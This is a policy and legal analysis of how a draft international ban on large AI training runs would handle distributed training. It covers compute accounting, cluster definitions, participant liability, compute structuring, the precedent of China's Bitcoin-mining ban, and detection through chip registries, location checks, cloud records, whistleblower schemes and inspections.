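Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and involved at least 70 participants. An equal share would be less than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the monitoring threshold. A ban that applied only to each operator's own computation would therefore miss the run. The draft avoids this because its limits apply to the run as a whole, but it doesn't specify when separate pieces of work belong to the same run.

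A DiLoCo network is fairly easy to classify as a single training run, since its nodes repeatedly combine their updates into one model. A relay like Teutonic's is harder, because a lawyer could describe its separate contributions as hundreds of small runs. Twenty successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each stay under the draft's limit for further training but would total 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A legislature could solve this by counting the operations behind the weights, whoever performed them:

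total for a model = its own training + the training of every earlier model it was made from,

with any shared ancestor counted once. If five groups each trained a copy from scratch with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and then averaged the copies, the combined model would count as 1.5 × 10²⁴ and break the ban.

This rule would need two adjustments, the first for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. Under a strict ancestry rule, a student who made a small change to one of these would commit an offence. For existing models, the count should start on the day the ban takes effect and include all later training by anyone, up to the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP.

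The other question is whether to count failed attempts. The losing entries in Teutonic's contests were part of the search for a better model, though they are not ancestors of the final one. The draft's definition of training already includes large searches over training settings, so a legislature would have some basis for counting the losing entries too.

### Machines "networked to perform workloads together"

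The draft also requires any "covered chip cluster" to be in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition, where inspectors can monitor its use. A cluster is covered if its computing capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Separate machines count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

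The last of these conditions sets no minimum speed or maximum distance. Two nodes with 16 H100s each, in different cities, become one cluster of 32 as soon as they start training a model together. If the nodes are outside a declared facility, their operators break the rule on the first day, long before the run reaches any FLOP limit.

The American executive order of 2023 had a much narrower test. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the order's reporting duty for clusters applied to single data centres with fast internal networking and a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, and a company could have avoided the duty by dividing them between two sites.

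The draft's wording may be too broad, because it applies to any shared workload and its definition of AI chips includes graphics cards. The volunteer network Folding@home could therefore count as one covered cluster. Replacing "workloads" with "training" would spare such projects, but operators could then claim their machines were only running a finished model. An exemption for named scientific projects would be safer.

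MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that distributed training was thus forbidden from the start. The ban is hard to enforce because someone could secretly collect thousands of chips, keep each node below the threshold, and deny any wrongdoing if an inspector found one of them. Having 16 H100s in an office is lawful. The offence is connecting them to other machines, which may leave no visible trace in the room.

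The threshold of 16 also assumes that each cluster works alone. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. That makes an illegal run on one unregistered cluster impractically slow. Ten such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks.

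The threshold would cover participants in some existing networks but not others. Each Covenant-72B participant needed eight B200s, which by Nvidia's specifications have the capacity of about 18 H100s. Every participant would therefore have had to register, even if they had never connected to anyone else. The home graphics cards in Pluralis's runs would each be far below the threshold.

The draft makes one part of a prosecution easier by presuming that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. Prosecutors would still have to prove the size of the run. A national law could help by requiring anyone with more than a few data-centre chips to keep records of what the chips were doing. Failing to keep them would be an offence that an inspector could establish from a single site.

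### The limit on memory

In 2026 MIRI added a second test to the cluster definition. A cluster is now also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

A node's memory limits how large a model it can hold. Under the original rule, an evader could choose older chips that are slow but have plenty of memory. Rahman's example is a node of 50 A100s, which has slightly less computing capacity than 16 H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Under the new rule, an unregistered node could contain only 16 A100s, with about a third of the computing capacity of the 50. According to Rahman, this reduces the largest model that fits on one unregistered node from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. The evader must either train a smaller model or split a larger one across nodes, and either choice wastes computation.

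MIRI writes that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while Rahman estimates an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Starting from Rahman's figure of $31 million, the hardware would cost close to $60 million by MIRI's estimate and about $46 million by his. Rahman's estimate is the better guide because his paper is more recent and specifies the size of the run. Both estimate that the number of nodes would rise about fivefold. For a rich developer, the extra sites and staff would probably be a bigger problem than the extra money.

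However, the memory limit does not help protect the treaty's own threshold. Rahman's cheapest network for 10²⁴ FLOP consists of two nodes with 16 H100s each. Each node has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the rule covers only clusters with more, so the cost would stay the same. His cheapest network for 10²⁶ FLOP uses the same kind of node. The limit mainly affects runs between these sizes.

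The draft also doesn't specify which type of memory it means by "accelerator memory". Rahman expects the rule to spare studios that render films, because their graphics cards use a different type of memory from AI chips. But if the term covers both types, a studio with 54 gaming cards of 24 gigabytes each would have to register. A legislature should specify the type it means.

### Who is liable, and for what

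The draft bars states from permitting any "entity" to conduct a prohibited run, but it does not specify whether someone who supplies one node out of 70 is conducting it. It is more explicit about prohibited research, which states must not assist by funding, hosting, supplying chips or helping people to collaborate. A national law could extend this list to training, but legislators would then have to decide how much each kind of helper must know to be liable.

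| Participant | Conduct a ban could punish | Knowledge that should be required | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Organising or directing a run above the limit | Knew the planned size, or ignored obvious signs of it | The software ran without anyone in charge |
| Node operator | Supplying machines to such a run | Knew the run was unauthorised, or failed to check | Contributed only a small share and did not know the total |
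| Cloud host | Continuing to rent out machines for the run | Knew about it, or received an official notice | Could not see what the customer was computing |
| Token holder | Voting for the run or deliberately funding it | Knew what the vote or money was for | Bought the token only as an investment |

The coordinator is the easiest case because whoever sets the size of the model and the amount of training text can calculate the total FLOP before training starts. The coordinator could honestly misjudge a borderline run, so a ban might allow a small margin of error for a developer who had declared the run in advance.

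Node operators differ in how much they know about a training run. In an open network, they can usually read the run's planned size on a public website. In a covert one, the coordinator may lie to them about what the software does. A rule that ignored what operators knew would punish those who had been deceived, but a rule that required proof of actual knowledge would give operators a reason not to ask questions. The law could instead require every approved run to have a public registration number and forbid operators to join a run without one. Operators could then check for a registration number without having to calculate the run's total FLOP.

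Cloud hosts need more protection, because they have many customers and no general way to read their work. American courts are reluctant to hold such companies responsible for what users do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because they knew the group behind it used their services. Liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrongful act. That was a civil case under a terrorism law, but a similar standard for training would leave most hosts safe from liability until someone told them about a particular run. A duty to identify large customers and act on official notices would therefore achieve more than the threat of prosecution.

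Token holders are the least directly involved in training. Many buy through an exchange and may not know which projects their token supports. A ban could follow the Ooki DAO case and apply only to holders who had voted with their tokens, because voting to pay for a prohibited run is an act a court can judge. A government could still cut off the money by freezing the payments, without charging the holders.

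Civil claims are another possibility. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, suggest that courts could treat the amount of training computation as evidence that harm was foreseeable. A coordinator who had knowingly exceeded a legal limit would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a dangerous model. This evidence would be weaker against an operator who had contributed for a week.

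### Compute structuring

Splitting a training run to stay below a threshold closely resembles a banking crime called structuring. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who divides $18,000 into two deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report is guilty of structuring, even if the money was honestly earned. A bank must add together cash deposits made on one day if it knows they are for the same person, and it must also report suspicious patterns of smaller payments.

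Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or altering computing work to avoid regulation. For instance, a developer might rent machines under ten customer names so that no account is large enough to trigger an identity check. Seferis and Fist think cloud providers could probably detect the practice. But each provider sees only its own customers, so none would see all the work if a developer spread it over five providers or bought the chips outright.

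Banks face the same difficulty, so they send their reports to one government office, which can compare them. Cloud companies would need a similar office. Rahman thinks regulators could also use financial investigators' methods to audit organisations they suspect of hiding purchases of computing equipment. The comparison with banks is weakest for chips that someone already owns, because running them produces no transaction to report.

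A large developer may also split a run for an innocent reason, such as getting enough electricity, much as a shop may deposit its takings every day. The offence should therefore apply only to those who split a run to avoid the law. Purpose can be difficult to prove, and the banking law against structuring (splitting cash transactions to avoid reporting requirements) shows that the exact wording matters. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a defendant knew structuring itself was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

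A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't need a separate structuring offence if it counts compute across the whole run, because splitting the work doesn't change the total. The offence matters for rules that apply to each site or customer, such as chip registration and identity checks. The draft treaty includes a version for chips, which bars states from breaking up clusters to escape registration and owners from rotating small stocks of chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

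### Whether compute thresholds can survive

Some critics think that distributed training makes compute thresholds futile. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, argued this in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in September 2024. Ball already doubted that thresholds would last, because computation keeps getting cheaper and a fixed threshold therefore applies to more and more developers. Raising the threshold exempts small models that soon match the older large ones. A model can also improve by spending longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training computation.

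Developers could also use decentralised training to get around identity checks at data centres. Both California's vetoed bill and a proposed federal rule would have required these checks for customers who used enough computation to train a large model. Ball wrote that such a rule gives evaders "precise instructions" for avoiding it, because they can split the run until each part is below the limit. He feared that, as in the war on drugs, prohibition would drive the activity out of sight and leave the state with less control than before. He was unsure whether anyone could train a model across facilities with different owners. Covenant-72B has since been trained this way, though it is far smaller than frontier models.

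His argument works well against thresholds that apply to a single facility. It is weaker against a limit on the whole run's compute, since four sites that each perform 3 × 10²³ FLOP still perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The difficulty is finding all four sites and showing that they are part of the same run.

Rules about chip ownership help because they apply before any training starts. A chip has an owner and a location whether or not it is in use. Rahman argues that a chip registry is especially effective against distributed training, which needs more chips than training in a data centre to get the same result. An evader would have to obtain all of them without registering any.

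The draft treaty doesn't take full advantage of this. It requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and for smaller holdings governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues considered registering every AI chip of this class but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the large clusters. They may be right about the total, but Rahman's network for 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 32 H100s. A ban meant to cover distributed training should require registration of individual chips.

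Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds on different grounds, arguing that computation is easy to measure and that developers can estimate it before a run. They propose using a threshold as a "filter and a trigger" for closer examination and updating it over time. This is persuasive for a reporting duty, where a poorly placed threshold gives some developers a little extra paperwork. But in a criminal ban, the threshold separates lawful work from crime, and no further examination follows to correct a mistake.

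More efficient training would eventually undermine both kinds of rule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²², and work that now needs a 16-chip cluster would need less than one chip. A registry would then have to include ordinary home computers. Their treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is its most controversial part. Without such restrictions, registration rules would work for only a few more years, even if they overcame Ball's objection.

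The draft lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. This keeps the limit current, but a training run that was legal when it started could become a crime partway through. A fair version would let the authority order operators to pause existing runs, and would punish only those who continued after receiving notice.

### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

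China has already outlawed Bitcoin mining, which ran openly across a large distributed network. Miners use specialised machines to compete at solving mathematical puzzles, and the network pays the winners in new coins. The central government announced a crackdown in May 2021. Provinces began closing mining sites over the next few weeks, and a formal nationwide ban followed in September.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the network from location data that groups of miners provide. It estimated China's share at about 46% in April 2021. Forkast reports that the estimate for China dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped in September to 30.47 exahashes per second, or about 30 billion billion attempts at the puzzle a second. By January 2022 China had 21.11% of the network, second only to the United States, according to Cambridge Judge Business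 School.

Nobody could have rebuilt that much mining capacity in a few weeks, so it probably never fell to zero. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that Cambridge's data suggest miners used overseas proxies to make their machines appear to be in other countries until they thought it was safe to stop. Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* quotes the researchers as saying that miners avoided the authorities by using electricity from outside the public grid and spreading their machines over many small sites.

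Other miners did leave China. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the United States' share of the network at 37.84% in January 2022, up from about 17% in April 2021. The rise alone does not prove that machines moved there, because the American share would have reached 31% if China's 46% had vanished and nobody else had added a machine. But the network's total capacity, which fell by roughly half between May and July 2021, was back to its earlier level by about the end of the year. The United States therefore had more than twice as much capacity as before, some of it in machines shipped from China and some in new ones.

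The network was about the same size as before the ban, but China's share had fallen by about half, so the ban seems to have removed roughly half of the country's mining. After the first six months, the ban barely affected the worldwide total, and its effect inside China did not clearly grow with time. Cambridge's country estimates end in January 2022, but Reuters reported in November 2025 that Hashrate Index, a company that tracks mining, estimated China's share at about 14%. The network was more than five times larger by then, so China probably had more mining capacity than before the ban, although newer and faster machines account for much of the increase.

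This is fairly strong evidence that a ban in one country drives part of a distributed network abroad and leaves another part operating in secret. It is weaker evidence about a ban on training, because training differs from mining in ways that mostly make it easier to suppress. Miners work independently and exchange very little data. They can switch off their machines, move them to another country and start again without having missed anything, whereas a training node has to keep up with a shared model.

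The incentives differ too. When many miners leave, Bitcoin's software makes the puzzles easier, so those who stay earn more coins for the same work. The ban therefore raised the reward for miners who ignored it. A training network has no such mechanism, and its tokens would probably lose value if governments banned its main product. Mining machines are also useless for anything else, so their owners had to move, sell or hide them. The owner of an AI chip can rent it out for lawful work, such as running existing models, and so has less reason to risk prosecution.

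But that lawful work could also provide cover. A warehouse full of mining machines had no innocent explanation in China after 2021, whereas a room of AI chips usually would. The people behind a banned training run may also care more about the model than about income, so some of them might keep going when a miner would have sold the machines.

### Moving from lawful to unlawful

Operators who joined a network when it was legal need time to leave. The United States Constitution forbids punishing people for conduct that was lawful at the time, so a ban could apply only to training done after the ban took effect. Registration duties also require fair notice. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the police as a former offender, because nothing suggested that she knew she had to. A chip owner who had never heard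 of a new registry could make the same argument, at least until the government had publicised the registry or written to known buyers.

The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find all covered clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. An appendix describes a slower schedule that begins with the largest sites.

| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | When authorities should have found it |
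|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| More than 16 | Within two years |

The schedule makes sense for ordinary data centres, since most of the world's chips are in a few large facilities. Distributed networks use the small clusters at the bottom of the table, which could remain unregistered for two years, the same length of time Rahman allows for a complete covert run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips. A government worried about distributed training could keep the schedule for inspections but require owners to declare their chips on the first day, with penalties for anyone who had not done so after a few months.

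The ban should halt synchronisation as soon as it takes effect and give operators a longer period to register or move their chips. If operators had 120 days to stop training, a coordinator could recruit more machines and try to finish the run before the deadline. The draft has no separate rule for unfinished runs. It treats all training on a model that existed before the treaty as further training, so a coordinator might claim another 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the computation behind Covenant-72B, for a half-trained model. A legislature could exclude unfinished models from the allowance.

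Buying all of the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents would cost around $490 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, but most owners would not need a buy-back. Their plan lets large data centres stay where they are, in private hands, under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters could move their chips into such a facility and keep using them remotely. Governments could offer them cheap electricity in return or buy the chips outright. Under the plan, governments would also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret. Scher and colleagues expect these offers to work best for clusters of roughly 16 to 100 chips, which are hard to find by other means.

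An amnesty would encourage people who had missed the deadline to come forward. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and many shotguns. Owners could hand in the banned weapons for payment during an amnesty that lasted about a year, and the government collected roughly 650,000 guns. Chip owners might be easier to persuade than gun owners, because they could register their chips and keep earning money from them.

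The draft treaty has no general amnesty. It protects people who report violations in good faith, including from retaliatory criminal charges, and this protection could cover an operator who exposed a hidden network. It would not obviously help an operator who only wanted to leave the network. A national law could promise such operators immunity from penalties for registering late if they disconnected from the network and surrendered their records.

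The amnesty should also deal with checkpoints, since an operator who gives up the chips may still have a copy of the unfinished model. Scher and colleagues do not think governments can stop people from using weights that are already public. For unpublished weights, the law could grant immunity only to operators who declare every copy and either hand it over or delete it, although inspectors could not be certain that an operator had kept none.

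## How a covert training network could be found

A registration deadline and an amnesty only reach operators who are willing to come forward, so the authorities have to find the rest. The usual way to find a large training run is to look for its building, which works badly when a developer has split the run into small nodes. But a split run needs more chips, premises, staff and payments than the same run in one place, and all of these leave traces.

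### Which signs fade and which grow

Rahman's cheapest network for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 4,706 nodes with 16 H100s each. In one building, those 75,000 chips would draw about 52 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs a large grid connection and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Spread over 4,706 sites, the same load is about 11 kilowatts per site, which is normal for a workshop or a small restaurant.

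Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring good enough today to find large clusters. A node with 16 H100s would use about 260 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with about 3,600 for training BLOOM, an open model from 2022. Power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari adds that no published study measures how often it would raise false alarms.

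Heat can still help confirm a suspicion, though it may not reveal what is inside a building. In May 2021, police near Birmingham in England got a tip that many people were visiting an industrial unit, and a police drone found that the building was unusually hot. They raided it expecting a cannabis farm and found about 100 machines mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity.

Other signs increase with the number of nodes, because each node needs premises, an electricity account, an internet connection and someone to install and repair the machines. Rahman's network for 10²⁵ FLOP has 34 nodes, or around 170 if the law also limits memory. But his network for 10²⁴ FLOP has only two, so a small illegal run would leave few signs of either kind.

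### Chip registries and location checks

In a chip registry, manufacturers report each chip's serial number and first buyer, and owners then report every sale, move and disposal. The authority compares these reports with delivery records and with what it finds on occasional visits, and investigates any chip it cannot account for. A mismatch shows that a chip is missing or that somebody holds one unlawfully, but not what the chip has been computing.

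Location checks would test whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond must come from a chip within about 100 kilometres. Several servers can narrow the area. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that a delayed reply only widens the area where the chip might be, which can look suspicious.

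The method is fairly cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that it would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus a firmware update that might cost less than $1 million.

However, the check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 1,250 square miles, twice the area of Greater London. The check can therefore show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in China, but it can't identify the building the chip is in.

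Chips that stop responding to location checks would be the more useful signal of a covert network inside one country. Rahman expects a large number of unresponsive chips to alert the authorities. A few would mean much less, since chips also break or sit in storage. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that they have "significant shortcomings" and physical inspections would be needed to follow up the leads. One weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key that proves its identity. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. The method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

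The United States is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether someone has diverted an advanced chip to a country such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options. Chip makers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill.

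The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its actions support his account. In late November it announced that foreign neoclouds, firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to run its location software, Fleet Intelligence. It has given no start date for this requirement, but the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery.

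Even if the act passes, it would do little to find a covert network in the United States, because it applies to exported chips. It is meant to stop smuggling, and it would not reveal that a chip that is where it should be was being used in a forbidden run.

### Hardware that could count operations

A chip that recorded its own training work would come much closer to proving an offence. Nvidia's H100 already counts arithmetic operations and data transfers, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and Ansari thinks a hostile owner could easily tamper with them. Other designs add many small security circuits to the chip, or a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving. The small circuits would take up less than 1% of the space on an H100. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four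 years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

The Chip Security Act would not advance such enforcement hardware. Its text rules out requiring anything that hinders how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

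When an operator rents machines, the cloud company already records which chips the operator used, for how long, and how much data moved between them, in order to bill customers and prevent fraud. Identity checks would add the customer's real owners and stated purpose. Ansari rates the billing records as usable now and the identity checks as feasible soon.

Investigators can use these records to estimate the largest run a customer could have carried out. At 16-bit precision and 40% of its maximum speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take about 700,000 chip-hours, or 80 chips running for a year. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. To show that the customer was training a model, investigators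 would also need the software or the stored weights.

Automated classification can narrow the search for covert training. In one set of tests that Ansari reviews, programs that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who try to hide their training, and they are less accurate when a customer divides the training among several companies.

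For runs divided in this way, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests a government programme for sharing information between cloud companies. The programme would need to reliably recognise the same customer under different names, so the checks have to identify a company's real owners.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has begun to create such records. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to the total across "linked data centers" that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so dividing the chips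 among connected sites does not avoid it.

Suppliers have a strong reason to ask data centres about their customers. If a data centre withholds this information, the US export rule presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that data centres may have to find out who their customers' own customers are.

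The rule is a useful model for adding up computation across sites, but its limit is too high for this purpose. Rahman's network for 10²⁵ FLOP has 544 chips, each with about the computing capacity of an H100. The whole network would fall under the limit, even if one Chinese company rented every node.

### Purchases and payments

If operators buy the chips outright, investigators can collect dealers' sales records, customs declarations, leases, electricity contracts and banks' reports of suspicious payments. They can then look for connections, such as several new companies with the same owner that each bought a small number of AI chips. These records can show who paid for the machines and where they went but, like a registry, they contain nothing about the computation.

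Rahman argues that private firms in market economies could not easily hide purchases on the scale his networks need. The argument is convincing for a network that costs $3.8 billion, but much less so for one that costs $1.6 million, since many ordinary businesses could order 32 chips.

Smuggling cases also suggest that large purchases can stay hidden for some time. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each handled transactions of more than $100 million. That sum is more than three times the hardware cost of Rahman's network for 10²⁵ FLOP. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Investigators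 and journalists uncovered these cases, but often after the chips had reached their buyers, and nobody knows how many others they missed.

Governments may also be slow to act after they find a suspect. According to press reports summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department restricted exports to the company only on 23 November 2026, after the case had become a public scandal. A six-month covert training run could have finished in that time.

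### Paying insiders to report

Staff of a covert network can describe its purpose, which records of chips and payments rarely reveal. Under a whistleblower scheme, an insider sends a report to a secure office, which checks the details against other records and opens an investigation if the report seems credible. The insider receives a share of any fine. The scheme needs no new hardware, so it would work against networks that use existing chips.

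The US Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a whistleblower program for violations of export controls. Insiders could receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected, and the program would guarantee confidentiality and protect them from retaliation. The Commerce Department would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. According to the Office of Rep. Kean, foreign citizens could also claim awards, which matters for a network with nodes abroad.

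The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026. A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) on Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker. In June the bill was waiting for further action in the House, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Eastland does not list it among the measures that leaders agreed to add to the defence bill in December.

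One proposed scheme would reward people who report smuggled chips, but not people who report illegal training on lawfully bought chips. Rahman proposes a parallel scheme for unauthorised training. A legislature that adopted Rahman's scheme should not rely only on fines to fund the rewards, because a covert network may have no money left by the time a court fines it.

A simple calculation shows why large teams are vulnerable. Suppose that n people know about the run and that each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody reports in a year is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so

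chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| People who know | Within one year | Within two years | Within one year, if each person's chance is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 10% |
| 500 | Over 99% | Over 99.9% | 39% |

The 1% is an assumption, and the last column shows how sensitive the results are to it. The main reason to have a reward scheme is that it might raise that number.

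A developer that wanted to finish in half the time would need at least twice as many nodes and probably about twice as many staff, so the total number of person-years would stay roughly the same.

MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and that some of them would surely talk. Rahman's figures are far lower, at 4,706 nodes for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 34 for one of 10²⁵. A dozen people might be able to look after 34 nodes. If each had a 1% chance per year of reporting the network, the chance of at least one report over two years would be about 21%. Some of the dozen might also believe that they were maintaining ordinary rented servers, so even fewer people might know about the network.

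The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes people decide independently whether to report, when they share an employer, a set of beliefs and the same fear of punishment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a team is too loyal or too frightened for anyone ever to report, and that otherwise each member has a 2% chance of reporting each year. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report a year from 500 people falls from over 99% to 50%, and adding staff cannot raise it further.

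Staff on a state-run project are likely to stay silent. The government can choose them for loyalty, watch them and their families, keep them from learning what the whole project is for, and imprison anyone who talks. An employee of a private company can go to the police, but the police work for the government that runs a state project. The only safe place to report it would be a foreign government, and contacting one could count as treason.

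### Short-notice inspections

Most of these methods produce a list of suspicious sites that inspectors must visit. There, they can compare the chips' serial numbers with the registry, examine the software and logs, and look for stored weights and the addresses of other machines. These visits are likely to provide the first direct proof of training. Rahman thinks a single node could expose a whole network. What the authorities should do next depends on timing and their legal powers.

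An operator that can predict an inspection has time to remove evidence, so the visit reveals little. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version of the act that a House committee approved in March 2026 for describing inspections only as "periodic" and treating them as one option among several. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound.

In the United States, random inspections could be lawful. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required a warrant for workplace safety inspections when the owner refuses entry. It also held that inspectors can get a warrant without suspecting a particular business if they chose it under a neutral plan. A law on AI chips could use the same approach for registered commercial sites. Private homes would have stronger protection.

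The international precedents are weaker than they first appear. Rahman cites the United States and Russia inspecting each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011. But their treaty set 18 as a maximum, inspectors visited only declared facilities, and the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections of undeclared sites at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

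Inspectors also need good leads. Suppose that a country has 10,000 small sites with AI chips and that 34 belong to a covert network. Eighteen random inspections would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the 34. Now suppose that the authorities first screen all the sites using purchase and electricity records, and that the screening correctly classifies 95% of the sites in the network and 95% of the other sites. It would produce a list of about 530 suspected sites, including about 32 in the network. Eighteen random inspections from that list would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one site in the network.

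### Informants and intercepted messages

Intelligence agencies can look for a network that has left no useful records. They recruit informants among suppliers and engineers, intercept messages between organisers, and compare what they learn with satellite images and trade data. Scher and colleagues expect coalition countries to use their agencies this way alongside domestic police. A message about the size of a model or the need to avoid inspectors could prove intent, which chip records cannot. But the agency may withhold the message from a court to protect its source. Police would then need separate evidence, for example from inspecting the site.

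Watching internet traffic for signs of training is less promising. Most traffic is encrypted, so observers see only its volume and route, and operators can disguise those patterns. Rahman thinks evaders have the advantage, though he calls for more research.

### How Rahman rates six countermeasures

Rahman rates six measures on how well they would work if a government put them into practice.

| Measure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
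|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower schemes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are Rahman's own judgement. No government has tried the measures against a covert training network, and he did not test them in his simulator, except for how bandwidth and memory affect cost. The table leaves out financial and procurement intelligence, although he thinks it is very well suited to finding such networks.

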